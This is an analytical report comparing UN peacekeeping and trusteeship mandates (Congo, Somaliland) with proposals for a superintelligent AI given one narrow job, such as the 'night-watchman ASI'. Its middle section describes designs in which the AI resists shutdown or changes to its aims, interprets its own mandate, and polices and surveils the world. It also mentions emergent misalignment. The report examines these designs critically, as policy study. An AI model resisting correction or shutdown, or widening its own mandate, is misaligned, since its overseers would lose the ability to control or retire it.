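# Keeping a powerful AI's mandate narrow: lessons from peacekeeping and trusteeship

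## Mandates, trustees and the ways a mandate grows

Some writers on artificial intelligence propose giving a very powerful AI one limited job, such as preventing war or the creation of weapons that could end civilisation, and leaving everything else to people. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes one such design, a night-watchman AI. This is an artificial superintelligence (ASI, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task) whose only purpose is to keep the peace. The worry about any plan of this kind is that the job would grow into government. An AI that must prevent war has to know who is arming. It then has some reason to find out why and to address the causes, which may lie in a country's economy or politics.

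Nobody has built such a system, so there is no direct evidence, but there is a good deal of indirect evidence. For a century, governments have given outsiders limited jobs in other people's countries, such as monitoring a ceasefire or running a territory until its inhabitants can run it themselves. UN Today counts more than 140 UN peace missions since 1948. Most worked from a published mandate, so readers can compare what a mission was told to do with what it did. The comparison with AI is weak in one obvious respect: a UN force depends on governments for soldiers and money, and they can withhold both if they lose patience, whereas an ASI might need neither. On the other hand, an AI might follow its mandate more faithfully than an organisation of thousands of people does.

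In this report, a mandate is the written statement of what an intervener may and must do, for how long, and on whose authority. The intervener is the body, force or AI system that holds the mandate and acts on it. The principal grants the mandate and can in theory change or end it; for most peace operations, the principal is the UN Security Council. Mandate expansion is growth in the intervener's tasks or powers, either because the principal grants more or because the intervener interprets the existing mandate more broadly. The UN's *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) uses "mandate" more loosely, for almost any request or directive for action, and finds such directives in more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements since 1946.

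### From watching a ceasefire to governing a territory

The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping. The practice began in 1948, when the UN sent military observers to the Middle East, and the rules came later. The UN's 2008 statement of peacekeeping doctrine describes peacekeeping as a technique for preserving a peace, however fragile, after the fighting has stopped. Peacekeeping rests on three principles: the main parties consent, the peacekeepers are impartial, and they use no force except in self-defence and "defence of the mandate". The more a mandate requires, the more force peacekeepers can justify as defending it.

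Peace enforcement is coercion, up to and including war, that the Security Council authorises after finding a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Its legal basis is Chapter VII of the Charter, and it does not need the target state's consent. Chapter VII alone does not separate enforcement from peacekeeping, since the Council now often invokes it for peacekeeping missions too, where a state cannot keep order. The doctrine therefore distinguishes them by the scale of force and by consent. "Robust" peacekeepers use force tactically and with the consent of the host or the main parties, while enforcement may involve force on a strategic scale without that consent.

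Trusteeship goes much further. An outside power governs a territory and is bound to act for its inhabitants and usually to prepare them for self-rule. The UN set up its trusteeship system in 1945 to succeed that of the League of Nations, which had used the word "mandate" for its older version. In a transitional administration, an international body governs a territory temporarily. According to the doctrine, the Council has occasionally let a mission take over a state's legislative and administrative functions, either to transfer a territory from one sovereign to another or to administer it until its sovereignty is settled.

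A Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. The Council negotiates a peacekeeping mission's size, duration and tasks, then regularly decides whether to extend or withdraw the mission, and often rewrites the task list when it extends it (Di Salvatore, Lundgren and colleagues, 2022, *Introducing the Peacekeeping Mandates (PEMA) Dataset*). Committees of the General Assembly, where every member state sits, decide the budget.

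Many mandates have an expiry clause, which ends them on a set date unless the principal votes to renew them. A permanent member can then end the mission by vetoing its renewal. If a mandate has no expiry clause, a permanent member can keep the mission going by vetoing any resolution to end it, which is known as the reverse veto. A mission can also end because the host government withdraws its consent, either openly or by restricting the peacekeepers' movements until they can no longer do their work, which the doctrine counts as withdrawal in practice.

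### Limits on tasks, powers and time

A mandate can be narrow in at least three respects: its tasks, its powers and its duration. Tasks are what the intervener has to get done. Powers are what it may do to people in the process, such as observing, searching, arresting or shooting them, or making laws for them. Duration covers how long the arrangement lasts and who decides that it is over. A mandate can be narrow in one of these respects and unlimited in another.

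UN observers with a small task and limited powers have monitored the ceasefire between India and Pakistan since 1949. A separate observer mission to the same two countries lasted only from 1965 to 1966. A transitional administration has nearly all the powers of a state but is supposed to last only a short time. If an AI were told only to prevent war but could use whatever surveillance and force it judged necessary, its mandate would be narrow in the sense that it had a single task, but that would offer little reassurance because its powers would be unlimited.

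A time limit can be a date or an end state, which is the condition that completes the intervener's job. A date requires no judgement, but an end state requires a great deal, because somebody has to decide whether the police are competent or the peace is stable. Principals often break an end state into benchmarks, stated tests of progress that the intervener must meet before it leaves or hands over a task. A date, however, binds only one mission, and others can follow. Haiti, for example, has had ten UN missions since 1990, according to UN Today.

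When a mandate has no time limit, the UN's rule favours continuing it. The 2025 review found that more than 85 per cent of active mandates carry no instructions on review or termination. Peacekeeping is an exception, but the review also describes "inertia", a tendency to renew by default even where the review procedure is clear. According to IPS's *UN80* (2026), the General Assembly voted 168 to 4 in March 2026 for a resolution meant to fix this. The resolution, *Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review for an Efficient and Effective United Nations* (2026), commits members to put review clauses in all new and renewed mandates, and retirement clauses "as appropriate". It also reaffirms that a mandate stays valid until the UN has fully implemented it, it expires under its own terms, or member states decide otherwise. Interveners hold the most power over people under mandates tied to ongoing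 political situations with implications for peace and security. The resolution exempts these from its review of existing mandates unless members agree to include them.

### Five routes of growth

A limited mandate can grow by five routes.

1. The goal depends on wider causes. UN doctrine holds that a mission may stem violence for a while but is unlikely to produce a lasting peace without progress on policing, the rule of law, legitimate politics and economic recovery. An intervener that takes its goal seriously will find good reasons to work on all of these. Nobody has to want power for this to happen.

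2. The principal adds tasks. Di Salvatore and colleagues report a comparison of peacekeeping mandates to Christmas trees, on which each party to the negotiation hangs its favourite provision. Every addition is lawful and may be sensible, though the total can be something no one would have proposed at the start. Principals can also prune, and the same authors describe several cycles of expansion and contraction since the Cold War.

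3. The intervener reads its powers broadly. Mandates use phrases such as "all appropriate measures", and the people in the field have to decide what those cover. No vote takes place, so the growth may become visible only when someone acts on the new reading.

4. Local people come to depend on the intervener. Once a mission runs the airport or pays the police, its departure would do harm, and the host may be the one asking it to stay. The doctrine concedes that peacekeepers "may have little choice" but to start building institutions when nobody else is able to take the lead, although the UN neither designs nor equips them for that work.

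5. The test for leaving keeps moving. Where the end state is a matter of judgement, each setback is a reason to wait and each success suggests a further goal. The doctrine ties a mission's exit largely to the ability of national security institutions to "function effectively", a standard that a cautious official can always find unmet.

A mandate grows by formal decision only when the principal adds tasks. One route can also lead to another, as when a broad reading of the mandate in the field changes the situation and the principal later approves the change.

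### The Congo, 1960–64

The mandate of the UN's operation in the Congo grew in several of these ways within four years. The country became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Disorder followed within days, and Belgium sent troops without the new government's agreement. The government asked the UN for military help on 12 July, and two days later the Security Council agreed by eight votes to none, with three abstentions. The first contingents began to arrive within 48 hours.

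The force's original job was to see the Belgian troops out, help the government keep order and provide technical assistance. According to the UN's summary of the mandate, this help was to continue until the national security forces could do their work "in the opinion of the Government", so the host government would judge when the force had finished. In August the Council let the force enter Katanga, a mineral-rich province that was trying to secede, but forbade it to "intervene in or influence the outcome of any internal conflict" (quoted in *Peacekeepers in Combat*).

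The prohibition did not last. By September the Congolese government had split, and the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution to reinforce the operation. The Council then called an emergency session of the General Assembly, which the Soviet Union opposed but could not veto. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to help restore order throughout the country and to safeguard its unity and territorial integrity. The Assembly for Peace Handbook's *United Nations Operation in the Congo* (2024) calls this "arguably" an expansion of the mandate, which seems too cautious, because protecting a country's unity while one of its provinces is seceding means taking a side.

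In January 1961 Patrice Lumumba, the deposed prime minister, was killed in Katanga. The UN Security Council (1961) responded on 21 February with resolution 161, which urged the UN to prevent civil war by all appropriate measures, including force "if necessary, in the last resort". The resolution did not specify how much force this allowed, and members of the operation's Advisory Committee wanted to know. The UN tried to answer them in a legal memorandum of 23 March 1961. Within five weeks of the vote, the intervener was interpreting its own mandate.

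Resolution 161 authorised the use of force to prevent civil war. A separate paragraph urged the removal of foreign soldiers and mercenaries but did not mention force. UN troops nevertheless fought Katanga's mercenary-led gendarmes in September 1961, and the Council did not expressly authorise force to arrest and deport the mercenaries until 24 November. The UN force had orders not to influence the outcome of an internal conflict, but it fought again in December 1961 and a year later, and ended the secession in January 1963.

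The UN force did leave the Congo, however. According to the UN's history of the operation, the force numbered nearly 20,000 at its peak and began to withdraw in February 1963, aiming to finish by the end of the year. The Congolese government asked for more time, the Assembly allowed six months, and the last troops left by 30 June 1964. Civilian aid continued, with about 2,000 experts in the country at its height. Although the operation's tasks and powers had grown enormously, it ended only six months late, whereas the UN observers between India and Pakistan, who have far less to do, are still there.

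### Implied powers and the *Certain Expenses* opinion

The legal argument over the Congo reached the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, through a dispute over who should pay. Some members refused to fund the Congo operation or the UN force sent to Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956. They argued that only the Security Council could take action to keep the peace, so the costs of such action fell outside the budget that the General Assembly divides among all members. In December 1961 the Assembly asked the Court whether the costs of the two operations were "expenses of the Organization".

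The question involved the doctrine of implied powers, under which a body has the powers it needs to do its job even if its founding text does not list them. The ICJ had adopted that doctrine for the UN in *Reparation of Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), which allowed the organisation to bring claims for harm to its staff although the Charter did not expressly give it that right. Peacekeeping needed a similar legal basis because the Charter does not mention it either.

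The ICJ's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) supplied it, by nine votes to five. The Court tested the spending against the UN's purposes, which it called broad but not unlimited, and the foremost of which is international peace and security. It put the burden on the objector by saying that when the UN takes action that can fairly be called appropriate to one of its purposes, "the presumption is that such action is not ultra vires", meaning not beyond its powers. The Court added that the UN might still have to pay even if the wrong organ had acted, much as a company can be bound by an agent who exceeds instructions.

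In 1945 the drafters of the Charter had rejected proposals to give the Court the last word on its meaning. The judges therefore reasoned that "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction", which includes deciding whether an action really serves the purpose. They also held that the Congo operation was not enforcement action, because the UN had not authorised its troops to take military action against any state. Katanga was a province, so on that reading a year of intermittent battles there did not count as enforcement action.

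The opinion supports only limited conclusions. It was advisory, it concerned the payment of expenses, and it applied the presumption to the UN as a whole, not to a commander in the field. On the Congo, the judges relied heavily on the Council's and the Assembly's repeated approval of the Secretary-General's actions, so an intervener whose principal had stayed silent would have had a weaker case.

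But approval after the fact is a weak limit. Percy Spender, one of the judges in the majority, wrote in a separate opinion that questions about the legality of UN action rarely come up anywhere except inside the UN, where majorities rule, so in practice a majority can act beyond its powers. He rejected the idea that an organ could cite its own repeated excesses as evidence of what the Charter meant.

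## Proposals for a powerful AI with one narrow job

The night-watchman ASI would have to prevent war everywhere, whereas the UN in the Congo had to prevent civil war in one country. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 blog post by an AI alignment researcher, sets out the idea. It proposes that if people manage to build an aligned ASI, meaning one that pursues the aims its makers intend, they should have it keep the peace so that they can take their time over nearly every other decision about the future.

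### The assumptions behind the night watchman

The author imagines that several countries, such as the United States and China, are racing to build ASI, and that the race could end in war. In this scenario, ASI arrives within a year or two of a time when people still make the important decisions without much help from AI. But researchers have basically worked out how to train AIs they can trust.

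That last assumption removes most of the usual fears about ASI, but the author thinks the period would still be frightening. If many people have powerful AI, a small group could use it for bioterrorism. If one country is far ahead, a rival might start a nuclear war rather than accept permanent inferiority. The author imagines the night watchman as the central part of a treaty between the United States and China that would stop the race.

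The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea in political theory that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state is the smallest government that can still keep order. It protects people from violence and theft, and it preserves its monopoly on force, for instance by breaking up militias, because it could not protect anyone otherwise. The ASI would do similar work among countries and leave ordinary murders to national police.

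### How one duty becomes eight

The ASI's central duty is to prevent large-scale aggression, such as invasions, and catastrophes, such as genocide or the release of an engineered virus. The author expects warnings to be enough in most cases. If Russia were preparing to invade Poland, the ASI would tell Russia that the invasion would fail, and if Russia went ahead, the ASI would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. This approach is less suited to genocide, because governments often commit it inside their own borders. To prevent it, the ASI would need authority over how states treat their own people, which is a much broader mandate than stopping invasions.

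To keep the peace, the ASI also has to detect attacks in advance, so it needs surveillance, which the author wants to be "minimally intrusive". The author thinks this would be easy for invasions and trickier, though probably not very hard, for bioterrorism. But the minimum could still be high. A satellite can detect an army massing at a border but not a few people working in a small laboratory, so how much surveillance is needed depends on how easy the weapons are to make.

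The ASI must also stop anyone from building a rival that could defeat it. It would either block the training runs that might produce one or audit the resulting systems, possibly with extensive oversight of how developers train them. For the same reason, it would have to prevent people from shutting it down or changing its aims, except through procedures the founders had agreed on in advance.

The ban on rivals leads to a further duty, because countries will want better AI and a fixed ceiling would hold them back forever. The proposed solution is for the ASI to improve itself, or build more powerful successors, so that it can safely allow everyone else more. It might earn the resources for this by taking part ethically in the world economy. Each step is reasonable, but together they mean that the peacekeeper also regulates the AI industry and trades in the economy it polices.

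The other three duties have less to do with peace:

- The ASI would block premature claims to space. The author imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gave the other major powers parts of Canada and received the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. People today would reject that treaty, because its signatories did not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving up. If a country made a similar deal now and sent out probes to settle its share, the ASI should stop them. The author has no worked-out scheme for opening space to claims later.
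- It would prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as an authoritarian government that uses AI to make itself permanent.
- It would prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion. The United States, for example, could not threaten to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal.

These additions serve the author's broader priority for the period, "existential security", which means preventing major catastrophes without giving up much of the value of the long-term future. Almost any political question could affect that value. For example, an ASI that must prevent permanent authoritarian rule has to judge when a government has become too entrenched, even if that government is at peace with everyone.

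A comment on the post suggests that the additions may be hard to drop. Countries negotiate today knowing that they can go to war as a last resort. If an ASI rules out war, somebody has to specify what happens when talks fail, and a great deal depends on that choice. On Earth, the default could be existing property rights. Space has no such default because nobody owns it yet, so the founders might have to settle some of the questions that the night watchman is supposed to let them postpone.

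### Ambiguity, amendment and retirement

The major powers would first agree on a document setting out the ASI's duties. They would then inspect its development closely enough to be confident that the developers had trained it on that document and had not built in a hidden loyalty. The author is optimistic about reaching agreement and points to the US Constitution, whose drafters compromised over the slave trade and state representation because they all wanted a union. The example is less comforting than the author intends, since the compromises over slavery eventually broke down in a civil war.

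No document would cover every case, and *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* offers two ways to resolve ambiguities. The founders could set up something like a court, in which people, AIs or people with AI assistance decide what the mandate means. The paper leaves open how to appoint them. Or the founders could tell the ASI how to work out the answer itself. It might simulate a chosen panel of people and follow the agreement they would reach, or follow the result of a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their power. The second option would worry me much more, because the ASI would be interpreting its own mandate and nobody could easily check what the simulated panel had decided.

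Under the proposal, changing the ASI's duties or retiring it should be difficult and require a consensus of the world's major powers. The rules would not name the United States and China, which might no longer be important in a hundred years. Leaving them unnamed is sensible, but somebody would have to decide which countries count as major powers, and the proposal does not specify who. A consensus rule would also let any one major power block the ASI's retirement.

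The night watchman has no expiry clause and no end state. The proposal does describe it as a transition, after which countries might choose to form a world government. The ASI would let them do so, with no deadline, if nobody used coercion.

Some of the author's variants would divide the mandate. Separate AIs could deal with biological threats, unsafe AI and diplomacy. A Chinese night watchman could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else, although the author has no answer for what happens when the two disagree about Taiwan. Another variant has one system decide what to do, a second check that the decision falls within the mandate, and a third carry it out. In a weaker version, the ASI has no military power and relies on diplomacy.

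### Objections from readers

Many of the comments are about vague terms. One reader asked what the ASI would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a government began killing a regional minority and the minority tried to secede. The author would leave unforeseen cases to the interpretive process, but accepts, with regret, that the founders might have to write in an exception for Taiwan to get China's agreement. The exception would settle the ambiguity, but the ASI would then have to allow one of the invasions that people most want to prevent.

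Another reader doubted that any major country would give up invasion as a last resort, or "underhanded" tactics, since most negotiation involves using leverage. This reader also considered the rules on space unnecessary and unpopular. Other countries almost completely ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided much of the world between them. The author replies to such objections by arguing that peace is so clearly in the common interest that the powers would prefer a wide range of compromises to no agreement.

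One commenter suggested a way to keep surveillance to a narrow purpose. Police enforce many laws, so societies restrict what they may search. An agency that enforced only a ban on self-replicating weapons could reasonably search more widely, if it never passed on anything else it found. AI inspectors, unlike human ones, could have their memories wiped after filing a report. Another commenter replied that people would have little reason to believe a promise to search only for bioweapons, and that the precedent would tempt governments to use the searches for other things. That objection seems right, though a sufficiently transparent AI might help. The suggestion at least tries to limit the intervener's powers, whereas most of the original design limits only its tasks.

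Several readers objected to the monopoly on force. One described it as "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism" and preferred to speed up defensive technologies. Another called the plan a form of mass disempowerment and lock-in, and did not see how an AI could be in charge of the world and still leave it mostly alone. The author had anticipated this objection in the post, offering an "intuition" that the night watchman would avoid major lock-in because its role is limited and it would not decide, for example, how to allocate the universe. I don't find this very persuasive, because lock-in depends largely on whether anyone can remove the arrangement, and here a single major power could prevent its removal.

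A more sympathetic reader compared the ASI to the United States acting as world policeman, and asked what the AI would add. Countries can already make strong commitments if they want to, and powerful ones have rarely deferred to the impartial judges available to them. The reader thought impartial enforcement might be a gain if the AI could be trusted not to use its surveillance for other purposes.

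Finally, the plan assumes that alignment has been solved, and it fails if that is false. One commenter suggested that if alignment has been solved, it might be better to build an ASI that maximises human flourishing. The author decided against this because people would make better decisions about the long-term future later, when they are safer and have AI advisers. Another commenter raised emergent misalignment, in which training an AI to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. If traits generalise like this, an aligned night watchman would probably have values that went well beyond its job, and governments could not count on it to be neutral.

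### Earlier designs

The physicist Max Tegmark's gatekeeper AI has a much smaller job, which is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as one of 12 scenarios from Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. People still have helpful robots of slightly less than human intelligence, but technological progress is "forever stymied". Even a single task can have enormous effects if it lasts for ever. The night watchman's self-improvement is meant to avoid this outcome, but it makes the AI more active and more powerful.

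One commenter on the night-watchman post had independently proposed Guardian AI, which is nearly as narrow. It was inspired by Charles Stross's fiction, in which a powerful AI intervenes in human affairs only to stop people from creating other self-improving AIs. The commenter would probably have the guardian stop self-replicating weapons too, including bioweapons and perhaps one day nanotechnology, but thinks that general peacekeeping makes everything much harder. A country with a decisive lead might launch the guardian alone, or a coalition might set up a "Guardian Council" of AIs and human overseers. The council would have to monitor its founders constantly, because each would be tempted to evade it and seize the lead. The commenter does not expect this arrangement to be stable for long, but thinks it could be a stepping stone.

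The AI Nanny proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) would have an expiry date, but its job would be broad. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* describes an AI about as far above people as people are above apes, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a huge number of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out how to create a much more powerful AI safely. Its goals would also include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

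The nanny would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a limit Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary. If people still had not solved the hard problems by then, they could launch the nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for handing over. If they solved the problems after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which Goertzel thinks would be tolerable because life under the nanny would be pleasant. The nanny would have to be open-minded about the possibility that it was misinterpreting its goals, but Goertzel concedes that it could misinterpret that instruction too. He offers no remedy if somebody found a fatal flaw soon after launch, when it would be too late to undo the mistake.

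The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, has tried to define the narrow job mathematically. *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* collects Dalrymple's statements on the subject. In 2022 Dalrymple proposed a "night watchman Singleton", a single dominant AI that would do "no more and no less" than ensure a baseline of security for its citizens, who might include AIs as well as people. Everyone else could then have their own AI, because the night watchman would prevent those AIs from going to war. But if the night watchman failed, it could be the end of everything.

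Dalrymple suggests that many harmful actions cross a person's boundaries. One way to formalise a boundary is as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings, so that the inside and the outside affect each other only through it. Violence and pandemics cross the boundary from outside, so the AI should prevent them. Cancer develops inside the boundary, so the AI would probably have to leave it alone. Unlike a general instruction to protect people's lives, this approach gives a principled reason for the AI not to take over medicine.

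Dalrymple's formula assigns a negative number to any violation of a citizen's boundaries and zero to the absence of violations. It also counts how far each citizen falls short of a baseline of natural resources. The AI's score is the minimum across all citizens, so it depends only on the worst case. Once everyone is at zero, the AI can't raise its score by making their lives better still, which limits what it has reason to do. This limit is looser than it looks because the risk of a violation somewhere will rarely be exactly zero, so there will usually be more for the AI to do. The formula would also count a one-off assault, although the 2025 post leaves such crimes to national governments, and its guarantee of resources is already a modest economic policy.

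In *what does davidad want from "boundaries"?*, Chipmonk (2024) asked Dalrymple whether protecting boundaries would be enough for safety. Dalrymple agreed that it would not, and that the AI might need separate instructions about things like clean air and water. Dalrymple also pointed out that an overzealous protector might stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour, even when the patient had consented. The AI would need some account of when people may waive their boundaries.

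In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under the name davidad, Dalrymple described a related plan for an AI that would end the period of acute risk. Software would check the AI's plans against a model of the world and a formal statement of what the AI must avoid. The founding coalition might limit the AI's top-level policy to some number of decades, weighing the harm of temporary lock-in against the time researchers need to solve a more ambitious version of alignment. Dalrymple has since called this draft largely outdated.

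Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggests that the narrow job might not need a single powerful agent. It describes AI services that perform particular tasks, including developing new services, guided by concrete human goals. A commenter on the night-watchman post saw a broad similarity between its proposal and Drexler's "security services". The similarity is strongest in the variant that uses separate AIs for separate threats. A government could in principle replace one service without dismantling the rest, provided the services did not collude.

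### Plans that leave the job to governments

Several recent plans have a limited purpose but give the job to governments instead of an AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and verify their use. It would prohibit research that advances towards artificial superintelligence and research that "endangers the agreement's verifiability". The second prohibition protects the coalition's ability to enforce the agreement, much as the night watchman protects itself, so a narrow purpose can require supporting duties even when no AI is in charge.

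Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan from the nonprofit AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and share almost everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI). According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan would use the extra decade to solve alignment and spread power widely while keeping the process reversible. Those aims are broad, but the plan does not depend on putting a single AI that nobody can remove in charge of them.

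Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead proposes an organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The organisation would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The founders would be the United States and eight other countries, and members would agree not to train frontier AI outside the project without its approval. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

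The founders' leaders would all have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, so they could physically stop the work. The night watchman, by contrast, would have orders to prevent any shutdown outside the agreed procedure. The draft treaty is explicitly interim, and members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The draft has no provision for what happens if they cannot agree.

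The deadline is there because even a project with a purely technical purpose might end up governing the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how. The project has to decide what its AGI should do, and its board would probably make the final decision when the instructions are unclear. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm other countries and prevent them from building their own. It could give that power away, but nobody could force it to. This would be mandate expansion even though the mandate itself had not changed, since the project would still be doing what its founders set it up to do.

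Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also includes a narrower option, an international project that would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to automate AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Elsewhere, the series proposes a convention that would take effect when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties.

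The main designs differ at least as much in how they end as in what they cover:

| Proposal | Scope | Duration | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Restrain dangerous technology; help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Up to 200 years, with a possible relaunch | Cedes control to a more intelligent AI |
| Tegmark's gatekeeper | Prevent another superintelligence | Permanent | None |
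| Drexler's AI services | Many separate tasks | Depends on the service | No single agent to retire |
| Dalrymple's night-watchman singleton | Protect citizens' boundaries and a baseline of resources | No term given | None given |
| davidad's Open Agency Architecture | End the period of acute risk | Possibly some decades | The time limit set by the founding coalition |
| Guardian AI | Prevent rival self-improving AIs and perhaps self-replicating weapons | No term given | None given |
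| Night-watchman ASI | Keep the peace, plus seven further duties | No fixed term | Consensus of the major powers |
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Build safe AGI and control frontier training | Until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner | Members negotiate definitive arrangements |

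## Somaliland and South West Africa: trusteeship with and without an end date

Few of the proposed AI guardians have a fixed end date. Two trusteeships suggest that a date can make a large difference. In 1950 the UN gave Italy ten years to govern Somaliland, a former Italian colony in the Horn of Africa, and Italy left five months early. South Africa received a mandate to govern South West Africa, now Namibia, in 1920, with no end date and no agreed procedure for revoking it, and stayed until 1990.

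### Mandates and trust territories

The victors of the First World War took over Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces. They governed them under mandates from the League of Nations, whose Covenant described the well-being of the inhabitants as "a sacred trust of civilisation". The mandates came in three classes, which reflected how soon the victors thought the inhabitants could govern themselves:

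- Class A covered former Ottoman lands such as Iraq and Syria. The Covenant provisionally recognised them as independent nations, and the mandatory (the state that held the mandate) was to advise and assist them until they could manage alone.
- Class B covered most of Germany's African colonies, such as Tanganyika. The mandatory governed directly but had to suppress the slave trade and the arms traffic, and give other League members equal access to trade.
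- Class C covered South West Africa and several Pacific islands. The mandatory could govern them under its own laws as an integral part of its own territory, which came close to annexation.

Only class A mandates had a stated end state, and it had no date. Every mandatory power had to send an annual report to the Permanent Mandates Commission, a group of experts in Geneva. Inhabitants could petition the League, but only through the government they were complaining about. The commission did not visit the territories.

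The UN's trusteeship system had a clearer purpose and better inspection. Article 76 of the UN Charter, in *Chapter XII*, commits trustees to the inhabitants' progress towards "self-government or independence as may be appropriate" to each territory and the wishes of its people. A new Trusteeship Council examined annual reports, accepted petitions directly and sent visiting missions, although it had to agree the timing of visits with the trustee. States that administered trust territories held half the seats.

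The Charter set no deadline either. It also required the "states directly concerned" to agree to any change in a territory's terms, so a trustee could block changes to its own mandate. The Council could embarrass a trustee but had little power to compel it. *We Defend Nations Not Tribes*, a conference paper on Somaliland, likewise finds that the system it describes could not sanction or control the bodies that administered and supervised the territories.

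### Italian Somaliland, 1950–60

Italy was an unlikely trustee. It had lost its colonies in the Second World War and was not a UN member. Its fascist governors had imposed forced labour on Somalis. In 1948, clashes in Mogadishu over Italy's possible return killed 51 Italians and 14 Somalis. The Somali Youth League, the main nationalist party, told the UN that it would accept up to ten years of international trusteeship but would not accept Italian administration in any form. A rival coalition, which Italy financed, asked for 30 years of Italian rule.

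The researcher Mohamed Trunji describes the negotiations in a chapter of Carpanelli and Scovazzi's *Political and legal aspects of Italian colonialism in Somalia* (2020). Britain and Italy first agreed on an Italian trusteeship with no date for independence. In May 1949 the General Assembly rejected that part of their plan by a single vote. Six months later Italy got the trusteeship with a ten-year limit. The United States had proposed independence after ten years "unless the General Assembly should subsequently decide otherwise", and a Philippine amendment removed that exception. Trunji thinks the delegates chose ten years because it was politically acceptable, not because anyone had shown that the territory would be ready by then.

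The UN General Assembly's *Question of the disposal of the former Italian colonies*, adopted on 21 November 1949 as resolution 289, declared that Somaliland would become independent ten years after the Assembly approved a trusteeship agreement. It also created an advisory council of Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines, based in Mogadishu, so that outside observers could watch Italy's administration year-round. The Assembly approved the agreement on 2 December 1950. Under article 24, the agreement and Italy's authority would both lapse after ten years, with no vote needed to end them and no benchmark that could delay Italy's departure.

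The deadline obliged Italy to create a government that could replace its own. In 1956 it set up an elected legislative assembly and a Somali cabinet. The first prime minister was Abdullahi Issa, who had told the UN in 1949 that Somalis overwhelmingly opposed Italy's return. The country also needed a constitution, but according to *The process of drafting the 1960 Somali Constitution* (Trunji, 2018), the trusteeship agreement did not make clear whether Italy or the future Somali government should prepare it. The administration began drafting anyway, to have it ready in time, and appointed a political committee under the president of the Somali assembly and a separate technical committee.

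The date also made people ask early who would pay for the new state. A World Bank mission visited in 1956 and found that bananas, the main export, would be unprofitable without special treatment from Italy. The mission forecast that the end of that help could leave annual deficits of about $6 million each in the budget and the balance of payments, as Cohen, the UN's under-secretary for trusteeship, reported to the Secretary-General in a 1957 memorandum, *Economic and Social problems of Somaliland under Italian Administration*. The Bank thought that plans for financial aid should initially cover 20 years. Italy offered technicians but would not commit money, and it opposed sending a UN mission to assess the country's needs after 1960 because it considered this premature. Cohen concluded that the question of Somaliland's economic viability "remains wide open".

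An intervener with a flexible end state could have treated these deficits as a reason to stay. Italy's rule ended anyway, and the dependence continued as aid to a sovereign government. This was hard on the new state, but its government could choose among donors.

In August 1959 the Somali assembly voted 65 to none, with one abstention, to ask for independence before the deadline. In *Extract from a Report dated 7 September 1959*, Cebe-Habersky (1959), principal secretary of the UN advisory council, attributed the vote to party rivalry. A breakaway group had demanded independence by the end of the year, partly in response to suggestions that Somalia was immature and that the trusteeship should be extended. The majority passed a vaguer motion to avoid looking less patriotic. Cebe-Habersky saw no sign that anyone meant to speed up the move to independence.

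In December the UN General Assembly's *Date of the independence of the Trust Territory of Somaliland* (1959) brought independence forward to 1 July 1960. Under the same resolution, Italy and the Somali government were expected to broaden the bodies working on the constitution, change the electoral law and hold a referendum on the constitution before the trusteeship ended. The referendum took place in June 1961, almost a year after independence.

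The territory was unready in other ways too. Ethiopia and Somalia had not settled their border. The Somali language had no official script, so officials worked in Italian. The former British Somaliland, which had different laws and officials who worked in English, joined the new state five days after its own independence. The two legislatures had taken up the union only that spring, as Wieschhoff told the Secretary-General in April (*Somaliland*, 1960).

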